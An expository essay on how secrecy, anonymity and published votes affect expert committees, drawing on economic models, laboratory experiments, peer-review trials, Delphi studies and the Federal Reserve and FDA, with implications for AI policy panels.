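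For AI policy, this suggests that the kind of question matters. A virologist who has tested whether an AI model gives useful laboratory advice has a fair idea of how much he or she knows. Hardly anyone has a track record in forecasting the effects of AI ten years ahead, so forecasters have less basis for judging their own ability. If both had to answer under their own names, the reputation models predict that the virologist would exaggerate his or her independence and the forecasters would herd more. These predictions are hard to test outside a laboratory because nobody can observe how well experts judge their own ability.

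### Two members who must agree

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, model committees whose members privately know their own ability and talk before they vote. Suppose, for example, that a panel of two must decide whether hospitals may use an AI system. Both members must vote yes to approve it, and otherwise the status quo continues. At the outset, approval and refusal are equally likely to be right.

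Each of the two members is able with probability q. Able members always know the right answer, and the others are right with probability s, which is between one half and one. Members know their own ability but not their colleague's. First they both say which way they lean, then each can say how able they are, and finally they vote. Everyone later learns which decision was right. Outsiders then estimate the chance that each member is able, and the members care only about this estimate.

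**Secrecy.** Outsiders see only the decision, so they have to give both members the same estimate. Since the two will share the credit or the blame, they have every reason to be honest with each other. If either is able, the other defers. They can go wrong only if neither is able, which has a probability of (1−q)². Two less able members who agree follow their shared view, and two who disagree in effect toss a coin. Their chance of a mistake is then (1−s)² from agreeing on the wrong answer plus s(1−s) from losing the toss, which adds up to 1−s. Whichever decision is right, the committee errs with probability

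(1−q)²(1−s)

Under **full disclosure**, outsiders see the discussion as well as the votes. Members still say honestly which way they lean, but they all have an incentive to claim to be able, so colleagues can't tell from these claims who is more able. Each member then votes for their original view, even after hearing good reason to doubt it.

To see why, take q = 0.5 and s = 0.6, and suppose that Ruth, who is less able, leans against approval while her colleague Tom leans towards it. Ruth knows that her own view is right 60 per cent of the time, and that Tom's is right 80 per cent of the time, because he may be able. Combining the two views, she puts the chance that approval is right at 73 per cent. But able members never change their minds between the discussion and the vote, so if Ruth switches, outsiders will know that she is less able. If she holds out, there is a 27 per cent chance that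 she will turn out to be right, and outsiders will then put the chance that she is able at 62.5 per cent. Only holding out gives her a chance of a good reputation, so she blocks a system that she thinks the panel should approve.

When the status quo is right, an open committee errs only if both members are less able and both are wrong, which has a probability of

(1−q)²(1−s)²

When change is right, both members must hold the correct view for the committee to approve it. Each does so with probability q + (1−q)s, so the committee errs with probability

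1 − (q + (1−q)s)²

**Published votes only.** Outsiders see how each person voted but not the discussion. If members share their views, this could work as well as secrecy, because Ruth can defer to Tom in private without outsiders learning that she changed her mind. But able members would rather not share, because they stand out when a less able colleague votes wrongly and lose that advantage if the colleague copies the right answer. With the same values of q and s, an able member's reputation after the vote averages about 56 per cent if the two share everything and 62.5 per cent if they share nothing. If they share nothing, both vote for their own view, and the committee makes as many mistakes as under full disclosure. Fehrler and Hughes's main prediction assumes full sharing, but in their laboratory test, committees with published votes did about as badly as fully open ones.

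| What outsiders see | Errors when the status quo is right | Errors when change is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Decision and votes, if members share everything | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Decision and votes, if members share nothing | 4% | 36% | 20% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 4% | 36% | 20% |

Of the 36 points in the bottom row, 20 come from panels on which one member knew that approval was right and a less able colleague blocked it. Secrecy would have prevented all of those mistakes. The average error of an open committee simplifies to (1−q)(1−s), the same as for one randomly chosen member deciding alone, so adding a second member does not reduce the average error.

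These results depend on members knowing their own ability. Fehrler and Hughes point out that if members didn't know their ability but could still talk, as in Visser and Swank's model, their reputations would depend only on their first statements. They would have no reason to stick to those statements when voting, and disclosure would do at least as well as secrecy.

Fehrler and Hughes also find that openness favours the status quo, while Levy finds that it favours reform. Committee members in Levy's model can't talk to each other, so secrecy doesn't help them pool what they know. In Fehrler and Hughes's model, both decisions are equally likely to be right, so members have no expected answer to vote against.

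### When a wrong approval is much worse

An open committee makes twice as many mistakes on average, but it makes fewer of one kind. With these numbers, disclosure reduces wrong approvals by 6 percentage points and increases wrong refusals by 26. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong approval does more than 26/6, or about 4.3, times as much harm as a wrong refusal. In general, the threshold is

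1 + 2q / ((1−q)s)

This threshold rises steeply as the members get better. If 80 per cent of potential members are able, a wrong approval must be more than 14 times as bad as a wrong rejection, because a secret panel then makes very few mistakes of either kind.

Some AI decisions could plausibly meet this test. For example, approving a system that helps people make biological weapons may be far more than 14 times as bad as delaying a harmless one. But the advantage comes from the veto, and it depends on which option is the status quo. If the system is already in use and both members must agree to withdraw it, the same stubbornness keeps a dangerous product on the market.

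A secret panel could also be as cautious as one with full disclosure if it refused approval whenever two less able members disagreed, instead of tossing a coin. It would err 4 per cent of the time when refusal was right, the same as under full disclosure, and 16 per cent when approval was right, which is much better than under full disclosure. Members who cared only about their reputations wouldn't follow this rule, because outsiders would give them more credit for a correct approval than for a correct refusal, but members who also cared about patients might.

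In a 2015 version of the paper, Fehrler and Hughes note that adding members wouldn't change how anyone behaves, only how often the group goes wrong. With five members who must all agree and the same values of q and s, a secret committee would make a mistake about 1 per cent of the time, while an open one would reject a correct change 67 per cent of the time, because each extra member could also veto it. A majority rule would prevent many of these rejections.

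### What the model leaves out

In Fehrler and Hughes's model, committee members can't prepare, so Holmström's discipline effect can't help the open committee. With q = 0.5, disclosure would match secrecy on average if it led less able members to study enough to be right 80 per cent of the time instead of 60. That seems a lot to expect from a few more evenings of reading, but busy volunteers who would otherwise arrive unprepared might manage it. Iaryczower and colleagues think effort matters less on committees whose members have strong staff to prepare for them.

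Fehrler and Hughes also assume that members have no stake in the decision. In Mattozzi and Nakaguma's model, each member is biased towards one option and may abstain. Competent members know the right answer, and a public vote gives them a reason to choose it over the option they would privately prefer. Incompetent members would often do best to abstain, but abstaining in public looks like ignorance, so they vote anyway, often for the option they favour. Open voting leads to better decisions when biases are large, and secret voting does when they are small. Iaryczower and colleagues likewise estimate that on the US interest-rate committee, the wish to look competent and unbiased did more good than conformity and contrarianism did harm. Assuming that members have no stake seriously limits Fehrler and Hughes's case for secrecy, because experts on AI often have shares, employers or public commitments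 that favour one answer.

Visser and Swank find that members concerned about their reputations distort the information they share if their preferences differ greatly from those of the member with the deciding vote. An able panellist with a large stake in an AI company might therefore mislead colleagues in the private discussion that Fehrler and Hughes expect to be honest.

The model does not include bribery, but Mattozzi and Nakaguma cite several papers that find public votes make committees more vulnerable to interest groups, because buyers can more easily check that a member did what they paid for. Secrecy offers less protection when approval must be unanimous. If a company pays one member to block a rival's product and the committee approves it, the company knows that the member voted for it, even if every vote was secret.

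The model also assumes exactly two members, both of them real people. On an online platform, one person may control many accounts, and agreement between accounts is then weak evidence of who is right.

In these models, a committee is secret if outsiders can't see its deliberations. The members meet and know each other, and outsiders know who they are. This describes an appointed panel that meets in private and signs a joint report, but not a Delphi study. The models mostly concern reputation among outsiders, but a junior researcher may care more about what a senior colleague on the committee thinks. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) considers reputation among fellow members, on committees that never learn which decision was right. A Delphi study removes most of the concern about what fellow members think by hiding who said what, though this also makes it harder for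 less able members to know whom to follow.

Hiding the members' names from the public as well would remove the incentive that makes secrecy work in Fehrler and Hughes's model, where the two members tell each other the truth because outsiders will judge them both by the result. The experts who signed the study by Saeri and colleagues share a reputation in this way. Delphi panellists whose names never appear have no public reputation to gain or lose, so organisers have to rely on the panellists' interest in the subject, professional pride or a fee.

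## Controlled experiments on anonymity, status and answerability

### Two voters and an observer

Fehrler and Hughes tested their model in 2013 on 132 students in Zurich. In each of 20 rounds, a coin toss selected a blue jar or a red jar, and a committee of two voters had to decide which. Each voter had a one in four chance of being well informed, which meant receiving a ball in the jar's true colour. The others received a ball drawn from the jar, where only 11 of the 20 balls matched its colour, so their evidence was right 55 per cent of the time. The voters could tell each other which colour they had seen. They then chatted online for 90 seconds and voted. Blue was the status quo, and the committee chose red only if both voted for it.

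A third student, the observer, then learned the jar's true colour and estimated how likely the voters were to be well informed. The voters earned more money when this estimate was higher, but nothing directly for a correct decision. In the secret condition, observers saw only the committee's decision. In another condition they also saw how each person had voted, and under full disclosure they could read the discussion as well. The voters saw each other's messages in every condition.

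| What the observer saw | Errors when blue was right | Errors when red was right | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Decision and votes | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 16% | 51% | 33% |

The secret committees made errors at about the rate the model predicted, 25 per cent for either jar, and the fully open ones came fairly close to their predicted 11 and 56 per cent. The model also predicted that publishing only the votes would work as well as secrecy, but when the jar was red it led to nearly as many errors as full disclosure.

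Across both jars, the error rate was only about 6 percentage points lower under secrecy than under full disclosure. Each overall rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain the gap. The evidence that full disclosure reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other is much stronger. It prevented 12 or 13 wrong changes per 100 decisions when the jar was blue, and added 25 wrong refusals per 100 when it was red. If both jars are equally likely, full disclosure is the better rule only for someone who thinks a wrong change is at least twice as harmful as a wrong refusal.

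The students' messages help explain these results. In secret committees, 92 per cent of voters told their colleague whether they were well informed, and hardly anyone lied about it. Under full disclosure only half did, and 51 per cent of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. When only the votes were public, most voters were honest about how much they knew, but 19 per cent of the well-informed ones named the wrong colour at the start and another 5 per cent wouldn't name one. In the model, they do this to stand out when a misled colleague votes wrongly. In practice, observers judged each voter almost entirely on that person's own vote, so misleading a colleague did little to improve their opinion of the voter and didn't harm it.

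The damage was clearest when the jar was red, one voter knew it, and the less informed colleague had seen a blue ball. Secret committees never got these cases wrong, while committees with published votes got 23 per cent wrong and fully open committees 45 per cent. The model predicted that open committees would fail every time, because the less informed voter would never back down. But about 47 per cent of less informed voters changed sides when a colleague with the opposite view claimed to be well informed. Observers penalised switching less than the model assumed, and it cost these voters only 0.65 Swiss francs on average.

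In this experiment, keeping discussions private but publishing each member's vote led some of the best-informed members to mislead their colleagues. A government might choose the same arrangement for an AI panel, expecting honest discussion and some accountability. Real panellists may behave better than the students, who earned nothing for getting the decision right, or worse, because far more can depend on their reputations than the few francs that depended on the students'.

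### Hiding colleagues from each other

Delphi studies and many online forums hide speakers' identities from each other rather than from an outside judge. Much of the experimental evidence on this comes from electronic meeting systems, software in which group members type their contributions with or without names. In a meta-analysis of 12 independent investigations, the only reliable effect of anonymity was that people contributed more, especially more criticism. The meta-analysis found no evidence that anonymous groups make better decisions.

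Organisers promise anonymity in the hope of getting more criticism, but criticism helps only if the group acts on it. According to the meta-analysis, performance depends on the group's norms as well as on the software. A team that values agreement can ignore an unsigned objection as easily as a signed one. Some psychologists expect anonymity to increase conformity in such a team, because people who can't see each other as individuals think of themselves more as members of the group. Still, with only 12 studies, a modest benefit from anonymity could have gone undetected.

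*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial among AI researchers, run during peer review for the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Each paper typically had three or four reviewers, who wrote separate reviews and then discussed the paper on a typed forum. The team randomly divided 632 papers and 578 reviewers between two versions of the forum, one showing reviewers each other's names and one hiding them. In both versions, authors never learned who reviewed their papers, but the meta-reviewers who oversaw the discussions knew every reviewer's name.

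Anonymous reviewers posted an average of 0.53 comments per paper and named reviewers 0.46, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nearly all the extra comments came from senior reviewers, who averaged 0.49 when anonymous and 0.40 when named. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers posted about equally often whether or not they were named, contrary to the common worry that names silence junior colleagues.

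Visible names seemed to give senior reviewers more influence. Among papers with both senior and junior reviewers, the final decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' scores when names were visible (p = 0.04, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 per cent of the time). Since meta-reviewers knew the names in both versions, the extra influence probably came from how reviewers treated each other. The evidence is modest because the team tested several outcomes and found no difference in politeness or in the share of papers accepted. The result also doesn't show whether the decisions got worse, since senior reviewers may have been right more often and there is no objective measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

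In a survey alongside the trial, reviewers slightly preferred anonymous discussions. They rated feeling safe to express their opinions as the most important consideration and politeness as the least. About 7 per cent said they had experienced dishonest behaviour, at this conference or elsewhere, because reviewers could see each other's names. For example, a reviewer secretly on an author's side can give the author the other reviewers' names, and the author can then pressure them.

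Reviewers may also follow each other when there is no reputation to defer to. Rastogi and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and others in which reviewers saw scores from fictitious colleagues. They changed their own scores 47 per cent of the time, and lowered high scores much more often than they raised low ones. A later trial by Stelmakh and others found no sign that reviewers follow whoever speaks first in a discussion, so the effect may depend on what people see. Delphi panellists also see a summary of other people's scores between rounds, so removing the names may not stop them from moving towards the majority.

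### Where Delphi's accuracy comes from

A Delphi study differs from an ordinary meeting in that participants are anonymous, they receive controlled summaries between rounds, and their answers are combined statistically into a group answer. Because all three differ at once, a better result from the Delphi study doesn't show that anonymity caused the improvement.

OBrien (1978) concluded in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* that the method's validity was still unproven after 25 years of use. Rowe and Wright (1999) reported a better record in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi groups outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. In 12 studies, they outperformed the combined answers of people who had not interacted, while they did worse in two and tied in two.

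The 12 to 2 score is stronger evidence than the 5 to 1 score. If the methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would come up about 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent for 5 to 1, leaving out ties in both cases. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, also removed two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left a score of only 3 to 1 against ordinary groups.

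The stronger of these results provides little evidence about anonymity, because people who never interact don't know who gave which answer either. The 12 wins must come from something else in Delphi, such as seeing other people's answers and reasons and having a chance to revise. The comparison with ordinary discussion does vary anonymity, but its result is weaker and several other things change too.

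Averaging explains part of Delphi's accuracy. Suppose four people estimate a percentage whose true value is 12, and they answer 6, 10, 16 and 24. Their individual errors average 6 points, but the average of their answers is 14, only 2 points off. High and low guesses partly cancel out, whether or not anyone knows who made them. If everyone guesses too high, averaging helps much less.

Graefe and Armstrong's experiment comes closer to testing these factors separately. They randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and asked them ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. For example, they gave the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 1900 and asked for the share in 2000.

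Eleven groups used each method. Ordinary groups talked until they agreed on an answer. Members of nominal groups wrote down estimates alone, discussed them around a table, and then wrote final estimates alone. Delphi members typed estimates and comments at separate computers, saw everyone's answers without names, and revised their own estimates once. In the prediction markets, members anonymously bought and sold contracts whose final value depended on the correct answer, and the last price served as the group's estimate.

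| Method | Did members know who held which view? | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | Yes | 7.21 |
| Nominal group | Yes, during the discussion | 5.92 |
| Delphi | No | 5.62 |
| Prediction market | No | 7.07 |

The average error was 1.29 points lower in nominal groups than in ordinary meetings, although members still knew who was speaking. It was another 0.30 points lower in Delphi groups, which hid names and replaced talking with writing. Most of the improvement therefore came from making private estimates before and after the discussion and combining them statistically. The markets were also anonymous but did hardly better than meetings, perhaps because traders couldn't explain their reasons to each other.

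These comparisons are rough because the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant, but they are consistent with earlier research. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured methods. Graefe and Armstrong cite three studies that compared Delphi with nominal groups on numerical questions. One found that nominal groups were more accurate, and the other two found no difference.

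The students had no bosses or famous colleagues in the room, and they probably knew mostly the same facts. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse when participants differ in rank and hold different information. An AI panel may include a laboratory's chief scientist and a doctoral student who hopes to work there, so anonymity could matter much more. A cleaner test would give two such panels the same questionnaire, summaries and number of rounds, and show names beside the answers in only one.

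The students' opinions of the methods didn't closely match how accurate the methods were. They found face-to-face groups more cooperative than Delphi, and nominal groups the most satisfying. Yet Delphi members were the most confident in their group's answers, and members of ordinary meetings were the least confident. Delphi members also felt freer to participate than members of ordinary meetings.

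### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured the status effect directly. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, wrote a finance paper together and submitted it to a journal. The editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. The reviewers saw a manuscript with only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or no name. The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not have influenced who agreed to review.

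| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers stayed anonymous to the authors, so nobody could win Smith's favour with a kind report. Those who saw Smith's name gave higher ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers could check both in the manuscript, so reasonable trust in a laureate's untested claims is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may have influenced some of them.

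A name also affects who agrees to review a paper. In other conditions, the invitation itself named an author. Of those who replied, 39 per cent agreed to review when they saw Smith's name, compared with 29 per cent for Inoua's and 31 per cent for no name. Reviewers who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were milder than those who learned it only later. As a result, Inoua's disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained.

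The differences in the main comparison are very large, but they come from one paper and two names. Names can suggest nationality or ethnicity as well as fame, and this design can't separate those effects. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* provides non-experimental evidence in the same direction, from 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the articles where reviewers could see authors' names, even after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. Because conferences choose their own review rules, other differences between them may explain some of the difference in newcomers' share.

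Names probably influence how policy submissions are judged too. Civil servants reading hundreds of comments on an AI bill have less time for each one than a journal reviewer has for a paper, so they may rely even more on the names.

### When nobody can see who knows

Readers who can't see who wrote an argument also can't see whether the writer knows the subject. Huber and colleagues didn't measure this drawback. Their reviewers had the whole manuscript, and nobody knows which group's verdict on it was most accurate.

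Fehrler and Hughes's jars allow a rough estimate. Suppose two voters honestly report the colours they saw, and they toss a coin if they disagree. If neither knows which of them is well informed, they will choose the wrong jar 34 per cent of the time. If they do know, the less informed voter can defer to the other, and the error rate falls to 25 per cent. In general, with q as the chance that a voter is well informed, hiding this information multiplies the pair's error rate by

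1 / (1 − q)

Hiding expertise causes a larger proportional increase in such a pair's mistakes when more of the voters are well informed. The pair makes a third more mistakes when one voter in four is well informed, and twice as many when half are.

Larger panels can do well without knowing who their experts are. If ten members of a 40-person panel know the answer and each of the other 30 has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99 per cent of the time, because the ten experts vote the same way and the other members' mistakes largely cancel out. This works only if those mistakes are independent. If all 30 have read the same misleading article about AI, they will outvote the experts, and nobody will be able to tell from an anonymous tally that the ten dissenters knew better.

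Some early Delphi research suggests that anonymity hides less expertise than organisers assume. OBrien reviewed studies that gave similar tasks to experts and lay people. In one, 26 specialists in fields such as communications and consumer behaviour and 25 housewives made very similar forecasts about communications services in the home. In another, 192 engineering students and a panel of 58 senior scientists and science administrators gave similar answers about how technology would change American values. Professional forecasts of US national output between 1953 and 1963 were wrong by $10 billion on average, while repeating the previous year's increase gave an average error of $12 billion.

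These studies are weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter. Two groups can agree and both be wrong, and small panels can easily miss a real difference. Many of the questions also concerned values or the distant future, where expertise may help little. In OBrien's one exception, a comparison of health plans, experts produced much higher-quality plans, while consumers produced more innovative ones that the experts found unacceptable. On AI policy, knowing that a comment comes from a security engineer is more useful when the comment is about how someone could steal a model than when it is about how much risk society should accept. Organisers could therefore describe the author's relevant experience beside technical comments and leave it off the others.

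### Having to give reasons

People who defend attribution often expect it to make speakers think harder. Psychologists have tested a related idea by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgements to someone and comparing them with participants who don't expect to. These experiments vary whether a person must answer to a particular audience, not whether the person's name is published. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes matters worse. The literature has kept growing, and Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) identified 211 studies containing 266 experiments in work up to 2016.

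In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. The kind that does is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People must expect, before they make up their minds, to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They also mustn't feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

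When people know their audience's views, the easiest way to satisfy it is to agree, which produces conformity. When they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments to defend their position. If neither applies, they have to prepare for objections from any direction, which can expose weaknesses in their reasoning. Suppose a minister who has publicly promised to put AI tutors in every school asks a named adviser whether it is a good idea. The adviser knows which answer will please the minister. An adviser who expects questions from an experienced teacher of unknown opinions has a better reason to examine both sides.

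By these standards, panellists in a classic Delphi study give their reasons at a bad time. As OBrien describes it, those with unusual answers must justify them only after seeing the group's typical answer. By then, they have committed themselves and know what the audience thinks. Members near the middle don't have to explain anything, so a panellist who is short of time can avoid the work by moving towards the group. Dalkey found that, in most of the RAND experiments, opinions converged strongly over successive rounds. Some of that convergence may reflect learning, but requiring only dissenters to explain themselves would encourage it even if nobody had learned anything.

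Organisers could remedy this without naming panellists by asking each of them for reasons in the first round, before anyone sees the group's answer. They could also announce at the start that an independent interviewer will question some panellists in private, but keep the interviewer's own views undisclosed. The interviewer would need to know who gave which answer, but the other panellists and the public wouldn't.

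Organisers must also decide what people should answer for. Others can judge them by their results (outcome accountability) or by how they reached their decision (process accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on managing employees, reviews psychological experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging the process, but it also points out blind spots in that research. For long-range questions about AI, organisers have little choice but to judge the process, because nobody can grade a forecast for 2040 today. An interviewer can, however, ask which past cases the forecaster considered and what evidence would change the estimate. Panellists may learn to give well-prepared answers to these questions without forecasting any better, and organisers may not find out until 2040.

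## Committees and panels whose disclosure rules changed

A laboratory experiment can vary one rule and keep everything else the same, but its participants have little to lose. The Zurich students who misled their colleagues stood to gain or lose a few francs. Members of a working committee have careers to protect and keep meeting the same colleagues for years, so a change in their rules is better evidence of what disclosure does when the stakes are real. The effect of the change is also harder to isolate. Nobody assigns the new rule at random, and it often follows a scandal or political fight that could change behaviour by itself. The committee's members and problems change over the same years, and there may be no similar committee that kept the old rule for comparison.

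Researchers have closely studied two US cases. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, changed what the public could learn about its interest-rate meetings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale, changed when members of its advisory panels learned each other's votes. In both cases, the members sat in one room and knew who was speaking, so neither case tests the kind of anonymity used in a Delphi study.

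### The transcripts in the archive

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee meets eight times a year. It has seats for seven governors, who are based in Washington, and the 12 presidents of regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that nothing from the tapes was kept. According to Hansen and colleagues, staff did record over the tapes, but they first typed up nearly every word and kept a copy of the transcript in an archive.

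Most members of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would stop members from trying out half-formed ideas and leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Reserve nevertheless agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, as members had expected since late 1993.

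This case is unusually good material for research because the committee didn't adopt the rule to fix a problem with its debates, and the older transcripts record what members said when they thought no outsider would ever read their words. The public already knew how each member voted, and the new rule also attributed to each member everything they said before the vote.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first study to use the 1993 change as a test. Formal votes were little help because members nearly always voted with Greenspan, so Meade had read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each speaker accepted Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. Members disagreed aloud far more often than they voted no, but their spoken disagreement fell after 1993.

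A before-and-after comparison can't show that the transcripts caused the decline. The economy may have given members less to argue about, or Greenspan's growing prestige may have made him harder to contradict. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's united front to its internal dynamics, above all the power of the chair.

### What a computer found in the speeches

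Hansen and his co-authors looked for a comparison that would rule out such explanations, starting from how Greenspan's meetings ran. Members first described the state of the economy in remarks prepared over several weeks, while Greenspan said little. He then opened the second discussion by proposing a policy, and the others had to respond on the spot. Better preparation should therefore show up mainly in the first discussion, and conformity mainly in the second.

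To measure what members talked about, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Nobody tells it the subjects in advance. From 26,645 statements it produced 40 topics, including recognisable ones such as inflation and trade. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and the program treats each speech as a mixture of topics. Suppose a speech is 70 per cent inflation and 30 per cent trade, and the word "price" has a probability of 10 per cent in the first topic and 2 per cent in the second. Its expected share of the speech is then

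0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.076

or 7.6 per cent. The program works backwards from the words in a speech to the mixture most likely to have produced them. The researchers then used Meade's notes to find which topics went with open disagreement, which let them estimate how likely each member was to dissent from the mixture of topics in his or her remarks.

They compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after, for the 19 people who were members when the rule changed.

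| Average change per member | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% |

In the policy discussion, members gave longer speeches and asked each other fewer questions, much as Greenspan had feared. But some of this may have had other causes. The Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, and if editors removed small interjections, the number of recorded statements would have fallen. Central banking was also becoming more technical everywhere.

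The main test therefore compares newcomers with veterans. By the reasoning of the career-concern models, publicity should affect newcomers more, because outsiders know less about them. In simplified form, the researchers calculated

(newcomers after − newcomers before) − (veterans after − veterans before)

A recession or a new editing policy that affects everyone equally does not change this difference. They argue that the difference comes from members' concern for their reputations.

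In the discussion of the economy, newcomers responded to the new rule by quoting more numbers and raising subjects that their colleagues were not discussing. Compared with a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, a newcomer quoted about four more numbers per meeting than before the change; the average before 1993 was about eight. In the policy discussion, newcomers participated less and kept to a narrower range of subjects. Relative to that same colleague, their statements fell by 34 per cent of the earlier average and their questions by 52 per cent. Their estimated probability of dissenting aloud also fell by 3 percentage points more than that colleague's, where the committee average had been roughly 14 per cent.

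The evidence that newcomers spoke up less often is stronger than the evidence that they hid their disagreement. The result on dissent is no longer statistically significant if the program sorts the speeches into 70 topics instead of 40, or if the researchers use Meade's own notes in place of the computer's estimates. But when the researchers tested the data as if the rule had changed in October 1990, almost none of the differences between newcomers and veterans appeared, so the differences were probably not part of an older trend.

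### Better prepared, or better at following?

Newcomers brought more information to the meeting and then took less part in the argument. To judge whether the committee gained or lost overall, Hansen and his co-authors calculated an influence score for each member, using the same idea that search engines use to rank web pages:

w(i) = Σ s(i, j) × w(j)

w(i) is the influence of member i, and the sum runs over all members j. The term s(i, j) measures how closely j's later topics resemble i's earlier ones, scaled so that the terms for each j add to 1. A member scores highly if influential colleagues later discuss the same topics.

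After 1993, newcomers' influence scores rose relative to those of veterans. The increase was 2 to 7 per cent for influence later in the same meeting, depending on how the researchers measured resemblance, and 1 to 6 per cent for influence on the next meeting. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent. The researchers conclude that the discipline effect was stronger than the conformity effect.

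That conclusion is less secure than the findings about preparation, because it is hard to tell from the score whether someone is leading or following. The next-meeting score compares one policy discussion with another, and newcomers had begun to sound more like their colleagues in those discussions. If the committee's interests change slowly, someone who repeats today's common view will also match what everyone says six weeks later, and will look influential. The same-meeting score avoids much of this problem because it starts from the discussion of the economy, where newcomers had moved away from their colleagues' subjects. But on that score the evidence that they gained influence over Greenspan is weak, and by all accounts he was the person they needed to persuade. Hansen and colleagues also say their finding alone doesn't mean that US monetary policy improved.

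### Debate outside the room

Members who dislike speaking for the record can settle their differences elsewhere, as Swank, Swank and Visser's model predicts. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, wrote that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain how he was leaning. Hansen and his co-authors reply that the committee largely follows a federal law against private meetings of the whole body. They add that the regional presidents, who worked in other cities, had far fewer chances to talk privately with the chairman. When they left the governors out of the data, the differences between newcomers and veterans grew.

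This is a good answer to the suspicion that private talks created those differences, but it doesn't show where the governors argued. Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020), in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, maintain that governors negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. By their figures, governors cast 204 of the committee's 373 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, but only 4 of 76 from 1994 to 2013. Presidents' dissents fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6 between the same periods. They also cite a study by Cannon, which found that after 1993 governors cut back their comments much more than presidents did, and that the tone of governors' remarks stopped matching the state of the economy.

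The pattern is what one would expect if governors, who work in the same building as the chair, had started raising their disagreements with him privately, but it doesn't prove that they did. Votes were public before and after 1993, so publishing transcripts gave governors no obvious new reason to stop voting no. New appointments and Greenspan's authority may explain part of the change.

The Bank of England has tried to get the members of its interest-rate committee to prepare without pushing them to conform. They debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements of their positions on a second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years and to keeping the first day private. A panel on AI policy could easily copy this arrangement.

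The Federal Reserve is a poor guide to AI panels in other ways. Its members set policy themselves, have economists working for them, and see new data every month that may show they were wrong. Most AI panels only advise, and their members fit the work around other jobs. A five-year delay might protect a central banker until the end of a term in office, but an AI researcher could easily still have the same employer, or still want a job at the same company, when the transcript comes out.

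### Voting in turn and voting at once

The FDA consults advisory panels of outside experts when the evidence about a medicine is hard to interpret or the medicine is controversial. A panel typically has 11 regular members, who meet for a day before an audience and answer yes-or-no questions. The FDA publishes a complete transcript with every speaker's name. It followed the panels' advice in about 70 per cent of cases, according to *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010).

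Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted in turn, each giving their name and vote aloud, often with a comment. Under the new rule, all members vote at once, at first by raising hands and later by pressing buttons, and explain their votes only afterwards. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, call this "secret-public voting". Members can't see each other's choices in time to copy them, but the public still learns how each member voted.

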